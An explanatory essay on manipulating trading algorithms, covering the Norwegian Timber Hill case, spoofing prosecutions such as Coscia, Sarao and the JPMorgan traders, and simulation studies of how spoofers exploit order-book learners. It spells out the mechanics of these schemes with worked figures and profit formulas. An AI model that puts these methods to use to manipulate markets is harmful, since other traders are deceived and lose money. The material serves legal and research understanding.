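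The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment, *HR-2012-00919-A* (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), describes how the men exploited Timber Hill's program. A trader first bought a fairly large holding at the program's normal asking price, and the program raised both its buying and asking prices. The trader then bought a few shares at the new asking price, fewer than the program was offering, and the program withdrew the rest of its offer and raised its prices again. The trader repeated these small purchases until the program's buying price was well above the cost of the large holding, then sold everything back to it. The men also did the reverse, selling first, pushing the price down with small sales and buying back cheaply.

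The following example uses invented figures. The program starts with a bid of 99.50 kroner and an ask of 100.50, and moves both by 0.50 after each trade.

| Trader's action | Price | Program's new bid | Program's new ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys 1,000 shares | 100.50 | 100.00 | 101.00 |
| Buys 10 | 101.00 | 100.50 | 101.50 |
| Buys 10 | 101.50 | 101.00 | 102.00 |
| Buys 10 | 102.00 | 101.50 | 102.50 |
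| Buys 10 | 102.50 | 102.00 | 103.00 |
| Sells 1,000 | 102.00 | 101.50 | 102.50 |
| Sells 40 | 101.50 | 101.00 | 102.00 |

The trader pays 104,570 kroner, receives 106,060 and gains 1,490. Almost all of the gain comes from the 1,000 shares. If Q is the size of the large holding, d the step by which the program moves its prices, s the spread and n the number of small purchases, the gain on the large holding is

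Q × ((n + 1) × d − s).

With the figures above, that is 1,000 × (5 × 0.50 − 1.00), or 1,500 kroner. The 40 extra shares, which raised the price, cost the trader only 10 kroner.

Huberman and Stanzl's rule of proportional impact predicts this result, because the program changed its prices as much for a trade of 10 shares as for one of 1,000. If it had raised its prices by 0.50 for every 1,000 shares, the four small purchases would have lifted its bid by only 0.02, and the trader would have lost more than 500 kroner.

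The method also depended on a market with few other buyers and sellers, where nobody else disturbed the price. The traders usually finished within a few minutes to leave others no time to disturb it. They still risked their own money and sometimes lost it.

### From the exchange's alarms to the Supreme Court

The pattern repeatedly set off automatic alarms at the exchange. On 14 March 2008, trading in Odfjell's B shares became so heavy and volatile that the head of surveillance halted it. Larsen later told the *Financial Times* (reprinted by AmCham Norway as *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*) that the trouble started when he was "bored in Florida" and placed some larger trades. Police counted more than 2,200 transactions by the two men, according to Finextra's *Norwegian day traders accused of breaking Timber Hill algo and manipulating prices*. Prosecutors grouped the trading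 into 72 episodes and charged both men in June 2010.

| | Peder Veiby | Svend Egil Larsen |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes charged | 42 | 30 |
| Period | 21 November 2007 – 31 March 2008 | 9 January – 14 March 2008 |
| Profit before brokerage fees | 243,000 kroner | 156,442 kroner |
| Sentence, October 2010 | 120 days, suspended | 90 days, suspended |
| Profit confiscated | 165,000 kroner | 105,000 kroner |

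The profits average between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner an episode, or roughly $1,000.

Norway's Securities Trading Act, which follows a European directive, bans trades and orders that send false or misleading signals about a security's supply, demand or price. It also bans those that secure an abnormal or artificial price. The prosecutors argued that the men wanted to change the price, not own the shares, so their purchases signalled demand that did not exist. Oslo District Court convicted them under both bans on 12 October 2010.

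The appeal court acquitted them on 18 October 2011. It read "secure" to mean that an artificial price has to last for some time. The prosecutors appealed, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

All five judges nevertheless agreed that the trading matched the law's definition of manipulation. Justice Webster, who wrote for the majority, accepted that many people trade shares to profit from short-term price swings, but these traders had created the swing themselves. It was no defence that the trades were real and could lose money. The price was artificial because it came from the program's automatic response and not from ordinary supply and demand.

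The majority also rejected the appeal court's reading of "secure", citing a 2011 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. In that case a trader had pushed a share's price down to €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares. The price soon settled at €80.15. The EU judges ruled that an artificial price need not last for any minimum time.

### Why the judges disagreed

The majority acquitted because Norwegian criminal law has an unwritten exception for conduct that fits the words of a ban but that lawmakers did not mean to punish. Webster gave the example of an investor who splits a large order into small ones to hide how much he wants to buy. This misleads the market about demand, but nobody would prosecute him for it. In deciding whether the exception covered the two men, she looked mainly at how the market regarded their conduct and whether it had done, or could have done, harm.

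She conceded that the intention to manipulate was clear and that it served no worthwhile purpose. But she also cited the opinion of two court-appointed experts and several market participants, who considered the method generally accepted. The men had traded openly and given no false information. They were small traders, and Timber Hill had since stopped moving its prices irrationally. According to the Supreme Court of Norway's English summary (2012), they "did not in effect manipulate, but reacted to an inefficiency in the market".

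Webster's argument about programming applies well beyond this case. A firm may sensibly run an imperfect program because improving it would cost more than occasionally losing money to someone who learns its patterns. If the state punishes people for learning them, it restricts every other investor's freedom to adapt to a pattern the firm chose. Ordinary traders also make money by predicting what others will do. Webster found the case close and wrote that she acquitted "with doubt".

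Justice Tønder, joined by Justice Tjomsland, would have convicted. The examples of lawful price influence in the legislative history, such as supporting a share price during a new issue, all had some purpose besides profiting from the altered price, and in Tønder's view these trades had none. If the men had wanted to expose a flaw, they could have told the regulator, which was also the only body that could approve a market practice. Instead, they exploited it for months until the exchange caught them.

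Tønder also rejected the comparison with an ordinary bad trader, because a person who kept losing money this way would soon notice and stop, while a program continues until the people responsible for it find the fault. In the meantime, each episode showed everyone else false prices. The head of derivatives at the Norwegian bank DnB NOR had contacted the exchange several times because swings in one of the shares were affecting the bank's products.

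The evidence on harm supports the minority more than Webster allowed. She relied on the experts' view that other traders would not have been misled, because the men left part of the program's offer unbought at each price. But earlier in the same opinion she had accepted that only trained observers would see through the pattern, since the market could see which broker was trading but not that one person was behind all the trades. This weakens the claim that the men traded openly. The exchange had also halted trading in one of the shares. However, the known direct losses were modest and fell on the firm that wrote the program's rule, and the disagreement of two judges over where the unwritten limit lay is a reason for caution before imposing a criminal penalty.

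The majority's reasoning would not have helped the bank traders, who used their own clients' confidential orders. Larsen and Veiby bought and sold real shares, so the reasoning also did not concern orders that a trader means to cancel, which are the subject of anti-spoofing law. It offers limited protection even for genuine trades, because Webster gave weight to the small scale of the trading and the lack of lasting damage.

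The Norwegian public was less divided than the court. A financial reporter who followed the trial called the prosecution one of the most unpopular he had seen in the country, partly because many people felt that trading programs gave large firms an unfair advantage. According to the report that AmCham Norway reprinted, Larsen's lawyer, Halldor Tjoflaat, welcomed the verdict but was disappointed that the judges had not clarified the rules on manipulation.

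## Prosecuted spoofing of trading algorithms, 2010–2026

The Norwegian traders who beat Timber Hill's program won their acquittal partly because they bought and sold real shares. A spoofer, by contrast, moves the price with orders he intends to cancel. American courts have sent several traders to prison for spoofing since 2010.

Spoofing works well in a market full of trading programs. Trading on the large futures exchanges is anonymous, so a program that measures order-book imbalance counts a 50-contract order the same way whether or not its owner wants to trade. The program reacts within milliseconds, because the first trader to buy ahead of a price rise gets the best price. Like Timber Hill's program, it keeps responding no matter how often the same large orders vanish. Christopher Jordan, who had traded precious metals futures at JPMorgan, told the FBI that he spoofed "to mislead the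 market, to outperform the algorithms", according to the federal appeals court in Chicago (the Seventh Circuit) in *United States v. Michael Nowak* (2025).

### The American and European bans

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in July 2010, outlaws spoofing on futures exchanges, which it defines as placing an order "with the intent to cancel" it before it trades. Prosecutors must prove that the trader had this intent when he placed the order, but not that the price moved. A trader who cancels because he has changed his mind commits no offence. Prosecutors can also use older fraud laws, which cover earlier conduct. Jordan left his last trading job in August 2010, and a jury later convicted him of wire fraud.

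Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since July 2016, bans orders that give, or are likely to give, a false or misleading impression of supply, demand or price. It exempts traders who had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. A regulator can therefore start with an order's effect on the order book, but the trader's purpose still matters for the exemption. *Upper Tribunal turns trader in its latest landmark spoofing case*, a comment by the law firm Linklaters on a British ruling, suggests that the case may affect how individual traders keep records of their strategies.

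### Coscia's decoy orders

Michael Coscia was the first person whom a jury convicted under the American ban. In 2011 he commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and ran them for about ten weeks. The Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes one round of trading in copper futures:

1. The program offered five contracts for sale at $3.2755 a pound, slightly above the market.
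2. It placed large buy orders at $3.2740, $3.2745 and $3.2750, so that demand seemed to be climbing, and another trader bought the five contracts.
3. It then bid for five contracts at $3.2750 and offered 184 contracts on the other side, first at $3.2770 and then at $3.2765.
4. Another trader sold it five contracts at $3.2750, and the program cancelled the large orders.

The round took about two-thirds of a second. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so a gain of $0.0005 a pound on five contracts came to $62.50. Coscia's programs repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times and placed more than 450,000 large orders, and he made $1.4 million.

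One study found that only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to a change on a screen, so almost no one but other programs could have responded to his large orders. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders were filled, but only 0.08% of his large ones were.

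Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy", which Park took to mean that they should provoke the other algorithms. Coscia said in an earlier deposition that he had watched the screen and noticed more trading when one side of the book was larger than the other. Cartea and colleagues later measured this pattern in Intel shares.

The victims' witnesses said Coscia's large orders induced their firms to trade with his small ones, tricked algorithms into detecting a glut of sellers, and drove some traders out of the market. A witness from Citadel said the firm lost $480 in 400 milliseconds. One from Teza Technologies put its loss at $10,000 over an hour, and one from XTX Markets said its total loss was probably in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. The court accepted that nobody could calculate the full loss across thousands of anonymous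 trades, so it used Coscia's profit as an estimate. He received a three-year sentence.

### The claim that the law was too vague

Coscia argued on appeal that the ban gave no fair warning. Congress had put "spoofing" in quotation marks and referred to conduct "commonly known to the trade", but the trade had no agreed definition, the regulator had issued no rule, and the legislative record was almost empty. The judges ruled that the statute defined the term in brackets, as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...", so it didn't matter whether the industry had its own definition.

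Coscia also argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible separated his cancellations from theirs. The court distinguished them by intent. The owner of a stop-loss order, or of a fill-or-kill order, which is cancelled unless it can trade in full immediately, wants it to trade if its condition is met. Coscia's program cancelled its large orders after a set time, as soon as one began to trade, or once the small order had traded. The court also held that he could not challenge the spoofing ban on behalf of honest traders who might be wrongly prosecuted, because the ban clearly covered his own conduct.

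This settles Coscia's own case, because his intention was written into his software. It is less help to a market maker whose cancellations look suspicious and who has no such record of his intent. Michael Nowak, who ran JPMorgan's precious metals desk, and Gregg Smith, its top gold trader, argued in their own appeal that they had meant to cancel only if the order on the other side traded first. The Seventh Circuit agreed that a trader who is willing to trade under some condition does not intend to cancel, but it held that waiting for the genuine order to trade before canceling is how spoofing works.

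Nowak, Smith and Jordan also argued that spoofing was not fraud because the people who traded with them got exactly the contract they had paid for, and they compared it to bluffing in a negotiation. A Supreme Court decision earlier in 2025 had ruled out that argument, and the appeal judges added that a spoofer deceives the whole market about supply and demand rather than a single counterparty.

### Sarao and the crash of May 2010

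Navinder Sarao traded S&P 500 futures from London. In April 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, accused him of adapting an ordinary trading platform to place four to six very large sell orders at neighbouring prices. The program kept the orders at least three or four price levels above the best ask and moved them whenever the market moved, so they stayed visible to other traders but were unlikely to be filled. It cancelled nearly all of them. The CFTC counted more than 400 days on which he had used the program.

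Coscia's false orders moved towards the price of his genuine one, while Sarao's stayed well away from the best price, where a program that compared only the best bid and the best ask would have missed them. The CFTC argued that many traders, including automated ones, watch the total number of contracts waiting on each side. The exchange displayed the ten best prices on each side at the time, so Sarao's orders added to the visible total on the sell side and gave anyone who trusted that total a reason to sell.

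On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Sarao's program had been running for more than two hours before the crash, and the CFTC alleged that the program's orders, worth close to $200 million, had contributed to the imbalance between buy and sell orders. The official report by CFTC and SEC staff, published in September 2010, did not mention him. It focused on a large fund that was selling 75,000 index futures through a program set to match 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. As panicked trading raised the volume, the fund's program sold faster. Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin later reconstructed the day from detailed market data and concluded that spoofing was very unlikely to have caused the crash.

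Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, so no trial tested the claim that he set off the 2010 flash crash. He agreed to pay about $38.6 million in penalties and surrendered profits. In January 2020, after he had helped prosecutors with other investigations, a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement. The evidence that he spoofed is strong, but only weak evidence shows that he set off the crash. A program that sold by volume, regardless of price, explains more of it.

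### JPMorgan, Flotron and the proof of intent

In September 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million to settle American investigations into spoofing by its traders in precious metals and US Treasury markets over about eight years. In return, the Justice Department deferred prosecution of the bank. It was the largest spoofing settlement up to then, but the case against the bank was not tried before a jury.

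At the trial of Nowak and Smith, prosecutors had no software to show the jury because both men placed their orders by hand. The two often entered the genuine order as an iceberg, which displays only part of its size, and showed the false order in full, so the order book looked more lopsided than it was. Prosecutors compared how often the genuine and false orders traded, as they had with Coscia.

| Trader | Genuine orders that traded | False orders that traded |
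|---|---|---|
| Coscia, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Coscia, Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |
| Smith, selected episodes | 79.11% | 0.18% |
| Nowak, selected episodes | 90.11% | 0.22% |

Three former colleagues who had admitted spoofing also testified. One recalled Smith saying "There goes the business" after compliance staff warned the traders to stop. Another said Nowak had coached him before a compliance review: "Remember, every order we placed, we intended to trade." The jurors still deliberated for a week and reported a deadlock before they convicted both men in August 2022. They rejected the broader charges, including the government's rare racketeering theory (Stellmach, Kumar and colleagues, 2022, *Two Former JPMorgan Precious Metals Traders Convicted in Spoofing Scheme*). Smith received two years in prison, and Nowak a year and a day.

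In April 2018 a Connecticut jury acquitted Andre Flotron, a former precious metals trader at UBS, of conspiracy to commit commodities fraud, the only count he faced. Two former colleagues, who were cooperating in exchange for non-prosecution agreements, had testified that spoofing was common practice. Competition Policy International reported that the verdict was the first acquittal in a spoofing case since the 2010 ban. Conspiracy requires an agreement with someone else as well as a dishonest purpose, and juries give no reasons, so the verdict may reflect doubts about the agreement as much as doubts about his intentions. Prosecutors also failed to win a conspiracy conviction against any of the three JPMorgan traders. In these cases, jurors found a trader's own pattern of orders more persuasive than the claim that a whole desk had conspired.

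### Weighing the gain against the fine

The model that Cartea and colleagues built puts a spoofer's decision into numbers. A trader has to sell 30 Intel shares within five minutes. She can post sell orders at the ask and wait, or sell immediately at the bid, which brings in less and costs a fee. She can also post false buy orders large enough to make the book buy-heavy. While these are in place, buyers arrive at least five times as often, and the price tends to rise. In return she bears a cost φ for each second of spoofing, which represents the expected fine. She spoofs whenever

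q × D + F + A > φ,

where q is the number of shares she still has to sell, D is the extra price rise per second that the false orders produce, F is the value per second of selling faster, and A is the average effect of false orders that trade by accident. Because the first term shrinks with q, she stops spoofing when she has few shares left.

A spoofer needs large false orders to make a sell-heavy order book look buy-heavy. When Intel's book was sell-heavy, it held on average 1,513 shares at the bid and 5,833 at the ask. The book counts as buy-heavy only when there are at least twice as many shares at the bid as at the ask, so the spoofer would have to add more than 10,000 shares to the bid. The same calculation for Amazon, whose book was much thinner, gives about 420.

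The researchers ran the strategy 10,000 times for each level of fine. The revenue figures are averages before any fine.

| Expected fine, φ | Sold by waiting orders | Sold immediately | False orders that traded | Revenue from 30 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.04 a second | 5.9 | 24.1 | 0 | $2,999.69 |
| $0.027 a second | 15.7 | 18.8 | 4.5 | $3,006.76 |
| None | 24.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 | $3,011.82 |

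With no fine, spoofing adds $12.13 to the trader's profit, or about 40 cents a share. At that rate, the gain on 9,000 shares would be about $3,600. With a fine of $0.04 a second, spoofing for the full five minutes would cost $12, almost as much as it earns, so the trader doesn't spoof. She benefits when false orders trade by accident, because she resells the shares in a rising market. Smith, however, threw his glasses at the screen when one of his false orders traded, according to a colleague who saw it.

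The model's assumptions favor the spoofer. Other traders react to a false order book for five minutes exactly as they would to a real one, which pushes the price up by 52 cents. Coscia earned about 0.015% of a contract's value per round, against 0.4% in the simulation, and had to cancel his orders within a fraction of a second. However, the comparison between the gain and the expected fine (the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught) does not depend on these assumptions.

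### Enforcement in 2026

British regulators have recently succeeded without direct proof of intent. In July 2025 the Upper Tribunal upheld bans and fines of £223,400, £100,000 and £57,600 against three former Mizuho bond traders, the FCA reported. They had placed large orders for Italian government bond futures that they did not mean to trade, to help their smaller genuine orders. The FCA alleged that they did this on 233 occasions in June and July 2016 (*Jorge Lopez Gonzalez & Ors v The Financial Conduct Authority*). *Tribunal upholds spoofing decision despite no ‘smoking gun’* concludes that trading patterns alone can be enough for the regulator. The proceedings were civil, so the standard of proof was lower than in Flotron's jury trial. In the EU, Article 12 remains the basic rule, and national regulators enforce it.

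American criminal law on spoofing is now settled, at least in the federal appeals court in Chicago, which upheld the convictions of Nowak, Smith and Jordan in August 2025. Civil enforcement in the futures markets looks milder. In September 2025 the CFTC fined a Colorado trader and his firm $200,000 and banned him from trading for 12 months (Banares, *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME*, 2025). In December it agreed to permanently drop its case against an energy trading firm and its chief executive (A&O Shearman, *CFTC Agrees To Dismiss With Prejudice Spoofing Action Against Energy Trading Firm*, 2025). A week later its civil suit against Nowak and Smith ended in penalties of $150,000 and $200,000, with trading bans of six months and three years (FX News Group, *CFTC lawsuit against former JPMorgan traders comes to an end*).

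In June 2026 the SEC (2026), which polices share trading, accused Mingran Wang, a California day trader, of making more than $1.3 million between 2021 and 2024 by spoofing over 150 thinly traded American depositary receipts (certificates that represent foreign shares). It alleges that he placed the false orders through one broker and the real trades through another. Wang agreed to a judgment that leaves the financial penalty to the court, and the Justice Department filed criminal charges. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell took the case as a sign that American spoofing prosecutions "remain robust".

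A month earlier, the CFTC had settled *In the Matter of Sidney Lebental*, a case in which the false and genuine orders were in different markets. Lebental, who headed a trading desk at a global bank, placed false orders mostly in Treasury bond futures while his genuine orders waited in the market for the bonds themselves. The two prices move together closely enough for a false order in one market to shift the price in the other, so a program that sets its bond prices from the futures would be exposed even if its own market held only genuine orders. Lebental neither admitted nor denied the findings, which covered about 50 occasions in 2019. Seven years after the trading, he agreed to pay $200,000, or about $4,000 an occasion, and to stay out of the futures markets for 30 days.

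## Experiments on spoofing automated traders, 2017–2025

The court that sentenced Michael Coscia estimated the harm from his profit because nobody could trace the losses through thousands of anonymous trades. In a simulation, a researcher can measure the losses by running the same market with and without a spoofer and comparing what each trader earned. In three sets of simulations between 2017 and 2024, the spoofer's victims were the programs that read the order book, but the size of their losses varied widely.

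### How a learner reads the order book

Wang and Wellman filled their 2017 market with two kinds of trading program. A zero-intelligence trader, a type that economists introduced in 1993, estimates what the asset is worth to it and offers a price that would give it a randomly chosen profit margin. Some versions accept the best waiting offer when it gives them most of that margin, but none of them learns from the order book. A heuristic belief learning trader, or learner, estimates the asset's value in the same way, then uses recent orders to estimate how likely each price is to be accepted and chooses the price with the highest expected profit.

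A learner that wants to buy estimates the chance that a bid at price P will trade as

(T + S) / (T + S + U),

where T is the number of recent buy orders at P or lower that traded, S is the number of sell orders at P or lower, and U is the number of buy orders at P or higher that failed to trade. If a lower bid succeeded, a bid at P should have succeeded too, and if a higher bid failed, a bid at P should have failed. An order counts as a full failure after waiting 200 time steps, and as a partial failure before that.

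Suppose a learner values the asset at 110. Its memory holds two buy orders that traded at 100 and two sell orders at 100, and one buy order at 102 is still waiting. A spoofer then adds 200 false buy orders at 101, just below the best bid.

| Learner's bid | Profit if it trades | Estimated chance, honest book | Expected profit | Estimated chance, spoofed book | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
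| 100 | 10 | 80% | 8.0 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 101 | 9 | 80% | 7.2 | 2% | 0.2 |
| 102 | 8 | 80% | 6.4 | 80% | 6.4 |
| 103 | 7 | 100% | 7.0 | 100% | 7.0 |

The learner bids 100 in the honest book and 103 in the spoofed one because its formula counts the false orders as 200 failed attempts to buy cheaply. It does not need to interpret them as a sign of demand. After only 20 time steps, they count as 20 failures, which already cuts the estimated chance that a bid of 100 succeeds from 80% to 16%.

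### When reading the book pays

In Wang and Wellman's market, an asset's true value fluctuates around 100,000 over 10,000 time steps. There are 28 or 65 traders, and each arrives about once every 200 steps, sees the true value with some random error, and offers to buy or sell one unit. The traders also have private reasons for wanting more or less of the asset, so a trade can benefit both sides.

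Wang and Wellman tested nine versions of the market, which differed in the size of the shocks to the asset's value and the size of the traders' errors (typically about 32, 1,000 or 31,600). Traders could choose among seven zero-intelligence strategies and four learning strategies. The researchers ran 20,000 simulations for each combination they examined and searched for stable mixes, in which no trader could earn more by switching strategy. The full results are in a longer version that they published with two colleagues in 2021. The table shows the share of learners in the 28-trader market, with several figures where the search found several stable mixes.

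| Shocks to value | Traders' errors | Learners, honest market | Learners, spoofed market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 88% or 98% | 78% |
| Small | Medium | 100% | 91% |
| Small | Large | 100% | 87% |
| Medium | Small | 58% or 0 | 0 |
| Medium | Medium | 62%, 43% or 0 | 34%, 24% or 0 |
| Medium | Large | 100% | 81% |
| Large | Small | 0 | 0 |
| Large | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Large | Large | 87% | 97% |

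Reading the order book helps a trader who knows little about the asset's value, because other people's orders contain information the trader lacks. It helps less when the value fluctuates a lot, since recent orders soon go out of date, and more when the market is busier. In markets with 65 traders and no spoofer, those who learned from the order book made up at least 32% of every stable mix of strategies.

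Learners usually benefited the whole market too. In the 28-trader market with small shocks and small errors, traders captured about 99% of the possible gains from trade when learning strategies were available, and 92% when Wang and Wellman removed them. The exceptions were two 65-trader markets with large errors, one with small shocks and one with large shocks, where traders did slightly better without learners.

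### How much a spoofer gains

The spoofer in these simulations arrives at step 1,000 and keeps 200 units of buy orders one tick (the smallest price step) below the best bid. That is far more than the order book held on each side, which averaged 12 units with 28 traders and 30 units with 65 traders.

Prices rose slightly in every market that contained learners. The rise was at most about 40 ticks, or 0.04% of the price, in the smaller market, and it was smaller still with 65 traders. When most traders were learners, the rise kept growing, because each learner that bid higher gave the others more evidence that high prices were normal. Zero-intelligence traders pulled the price back. The effect also weakened near the end of trading, when everyone had collected more information about the true value.

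With 28 traders, spoofing reduced the learners' combined gains by an average of 184, about 1% of all the gains from trade, and the zero-intelligence traders gained 19. With 65 traders, the learners lost 238 and the zero-intelligence traders gained 40.

Wang and Wellman measured the spoofer's own profit by having it buy one unit cheaply, wait 1,000 steps and sell. This was profitable even without spoofing, because the price tends to return to its average. Spoofing during the wait raised the average profit from 201.8 to 206.1 in the smaller market and from 46.3 to 50.5 in the larger one. This gain of about 4 looks attractive only because spoofing is free in the model. The spoofer reacts instantly, so nobody trades with its false orders, and it pays no fees or fines. An expected fine of 5 per unit would have made spoofing unprofitable on average.

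When traders could change strategy in response to the spoofer, the share of learners usually fell, but it reached zero in only one of the seven small markets where learners had been present. Each trader was still better off reading an order book that was sometimes false than ignoring it, so the spoofer still had traders to deceive. Wang and Wellman conclude that spoofing will not die out without active measures. They also tested an exchange that hides part of the order book.

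### Two learners that are harder to fool

The 2021 version also tests two changes to the standard learner that a trader could make without help from the exchange. The tests use a market of 64 traders and one possible spoofer.

A level-blocking learner ignores all orders at one chosen price level on each side of the book. False orders placed just behind the best bid are at the second level, so a learner that ignores that level does not use them. Without spoofing, ignoring the second level did not measurably reduce learners' profits. Ignoring the best bid and ask reduced profits by 1.2% to 1.5%, because those prices carry the most useful information. When the spoofer was active, learners that ignored the level containing its orders kept the price close to where it would have been without spoofing.

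A price-adjusting learner calculates its best price from the whole order book, then shifts that price by a random amount. Bidding slightly below the calculated price usually made the learner much less money because it traded less, although a lower bid might seem to protect against an inflated price. Bidding slightly above the calculated price, by up to 80 ticks, worked better even in a market without manipulation. The learner traded sooner, and the additional trades gave every learner more reliable prices to learn from.

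The table gives the 64 traders' combined gains in the market with small shocks and large errors. The figures come from the best stable mix the researchers found in each case.

| Strategies that traders could choose | Honest market | Spoofed market |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | 42,100 | 41,690 |
| Standard learning and level blocking | 42,100 | 42,120 |
| Standard learning and price adjustment | 42,600 | 42,570 |
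| All of these, and both changes combined | 42,600 | 42,600 |

Price adjustment raised traders' profits but did not reliably protect them from spoofing. In the market with medium shocks and errors, traders that used price adjustment still lost nearly 200 because of spoofing. Learners that combined the two changes earned about the same with and without a spoofer.

The main weakness of level blocking is that it is also a fixed rule. In the tests that produced these totals, the spoofer always placed its orders behind the best bid and did not try to find the level that learners ignored. Wang and Wellman tested deeper false orders, but against standard learners. In the medium market, spoofing behind the best bid raised the spoofer's profit from 295 to 356, compared with 312 behind the second-best bid and 299 behind the third. A spoofer who has to avoid the blocked level therefore loses most of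 the extra profit, but not all of it.

### Who received the victims' money

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, simulated a larger market with 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 value traders that bought when the price fell below their own estimate and sold when it rose above it, and 10 fast traders that predicted short-term price moves from order-book imbalance. The spoofer bought shares and placed its false buy orders slightly below the best bid. Byrd ran 1,160 full trading days, 200 with an honest version of the spoofer and the rest with false orders of various sizes and distances from the best price.

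The next table gives each trader's average daily profit. The honest column comes from a second honest program that Byrd ran in the same market.

| Trader | Number | Honest market | Spoofed market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program or spoofer | 1 | $517 | $88,985 |
| Imbalance trader closest to the exchange | 1 | $1,985 | −$15,494 |
| Other imbalance traders | 9 | −$1,654 | −$267,769 |
| Value traders | 500 | −$30 | $1,011 |
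| Zero-intelligence traders | 500 | $55 | $3,661 |

Multiplying by the number of traders gives a total loss of about $2.4 million a day for the 10 imbalance traders. The spoofer received less than 4% of it, and the other 1,000 traders, who did nothing unusual, received the rest. If real markets behave at all similarly, a spoofer's profit is much smaller than the losses of the programs it deceives.

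Byrd suggests that the bystanders gained because the imbalance traders had been exploiting them and no longer could. But on days without spoofing, most imbalance traders lost money and the zero-intelligence traders made a small profit, which gives this explanation little support. More likely, the misled imbalance traders bought at high prices from whoever was selling, as Wang and Wellman's learning traders did.

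Larger false orders did more damage up to a point, and small ones drew less response. Speed also helped the victims a little. The imbalance traders' messages took between 21 and 399 microseconds to reach the exchange, while the spoofer's took only 33 nanoseconds. The closest imbalance trader lost far less than the others.

Byrd's traders could not change strategy, so an imbalance trader that lost $268,000 a day kept using a rule that a real firm would soon have switched off. These losses measure the damage a spoofer can do before its victims react. So do the learners' losses of 184 and 238, which Wang and Wellman measured with every trader's strategy fixed. Only their later runs, in which traders could switch, show the damage that remains after the victims adjust. Byrd also replaced the spoofer with a program that learned only from its own profits, and the program discovered spoofing by itself.

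### Why liquid markets are harder to spoof

In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a market maker to a market of 12 learners and 12 zero-intelligence traders. The market maker kept up to eight orders on each side of the book. The researchers varied the market's liquidity by changing the distance of those orders from the asset's value and the gaps between them. They ran each of the nine settings 40,000 times.

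Each time it entered the market, the spoofer placed fake bids for 200 units just below the best bid and a genuine order to sell one unit. Gu and colleagues compared three ways of pricing the genuine order. The simplest asked one tick more than the estimated value. The second used whichever markup had earned the most in trial runs, and the third used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. All three made a profit in all nine settings, but far less in liquid markets.

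The spoofer's best markup was 10 ticks in the most liquid market and 140 in the least liquid. In a liquid market it could hardly move the price, so it did best by selling many units at a small profit, much as an honest trader might. In a thin market it could push the price up and wait to sell a few units at high prices. The learners' losses were much larger there. Zero-intelligence traders gained in every setting.

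The market maker's sell orders near the true value protect learners in two ways. They add to S in the learner's formula, so low bids look more likely to succeed and the false orders have less effect. They also undercut the spoofer's sell orders, so learners who do bid too much tend to buy from the market maker first.

This protection depends on a market maker that the spoofer cannot fool. The one in these simulations sets its prices from the asset's true value. A real market maker has to estimate that value, often from the order book or recent trades, which is why Timber Hill's program could be manipulated. Gu and colleagues also mention a 2016 model by Enrique Martínez-Miranda and others in which liquidity instead helps spoofers by letting them trade more quickly.

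Gu and colleagues dropped the assumption that false orders are never filled. A spoofer that visited the market about every 170 steps sometimes had its false orders filled, most often in thin markets. One that visited every 50 steps earned 13% to 35% more, with the largest advantage in the most liquid market.

### Fooling machine-learned price predictors

A learner follows a formula that anyone can read, but other trading programs use neural networks, which find their own patterns in past data. A small, carefully chosen change to a network's input can produce a very different output. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples and first studied them mostly in image recognition. Wang and Wellman describe spoofing as an attack of this kind in which the attacker can change the input only by placing and cancelling orders.

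Two 2021 papers studied such attacks on trading models. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, by Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, found that an adversarial trader could cause networks that predicted price moves to make wrong predictions. The attacks limited the size of the changes to the networks' inputs to stay cheap. *Taking Over the Stock Market*, by Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, presented a single small disturbance that an attacker could add to a stream of market data at any time. It misled three trading algorithms on later data, even when the attacker did not know how the target worked.

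These experiments showed that a hard-to-read rule does not by itself protect a network from manipulation. They are weaker evidence about profits, because the attacks ran on recorded data, where no other trader could fill the added orders or respond to them. Changing a data stream also requires access that an ordinary trader does not have. Both papers concern price predictors that did one narrow task, so they provide little evidence about later agents built on language models.

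### What real order data adds

Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, looked for opportunities for spoofing on Coinbase, a crypto exchange. They trained a small neural network on records of individual bitcoin and ether orders to predict how far the mid price would move in the next second. Its inputs were the spread and the recent flow of orders, which it weighted by size, age and distance from the best price. For each new order, they then calculated whether a spoofer who had placed it could expect to profit from the predicted price change.

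One paper found that 31% of large orders could have spoofed the market. It dates these orders to four days in December 2024, but its data description gives a week in December 2022. The figure measures opportunity, not how many of the orders were false.

The estimate may also be too high. The network learned what usually happened after an order of a given size and position, and many of those orders were presumably genuine. A genuine buyer who places a large order may keep buying and raise the price further, while a spoofer cancels. But a program that has to react within a second cannot tell the two apart, so it should respond similarly to both.

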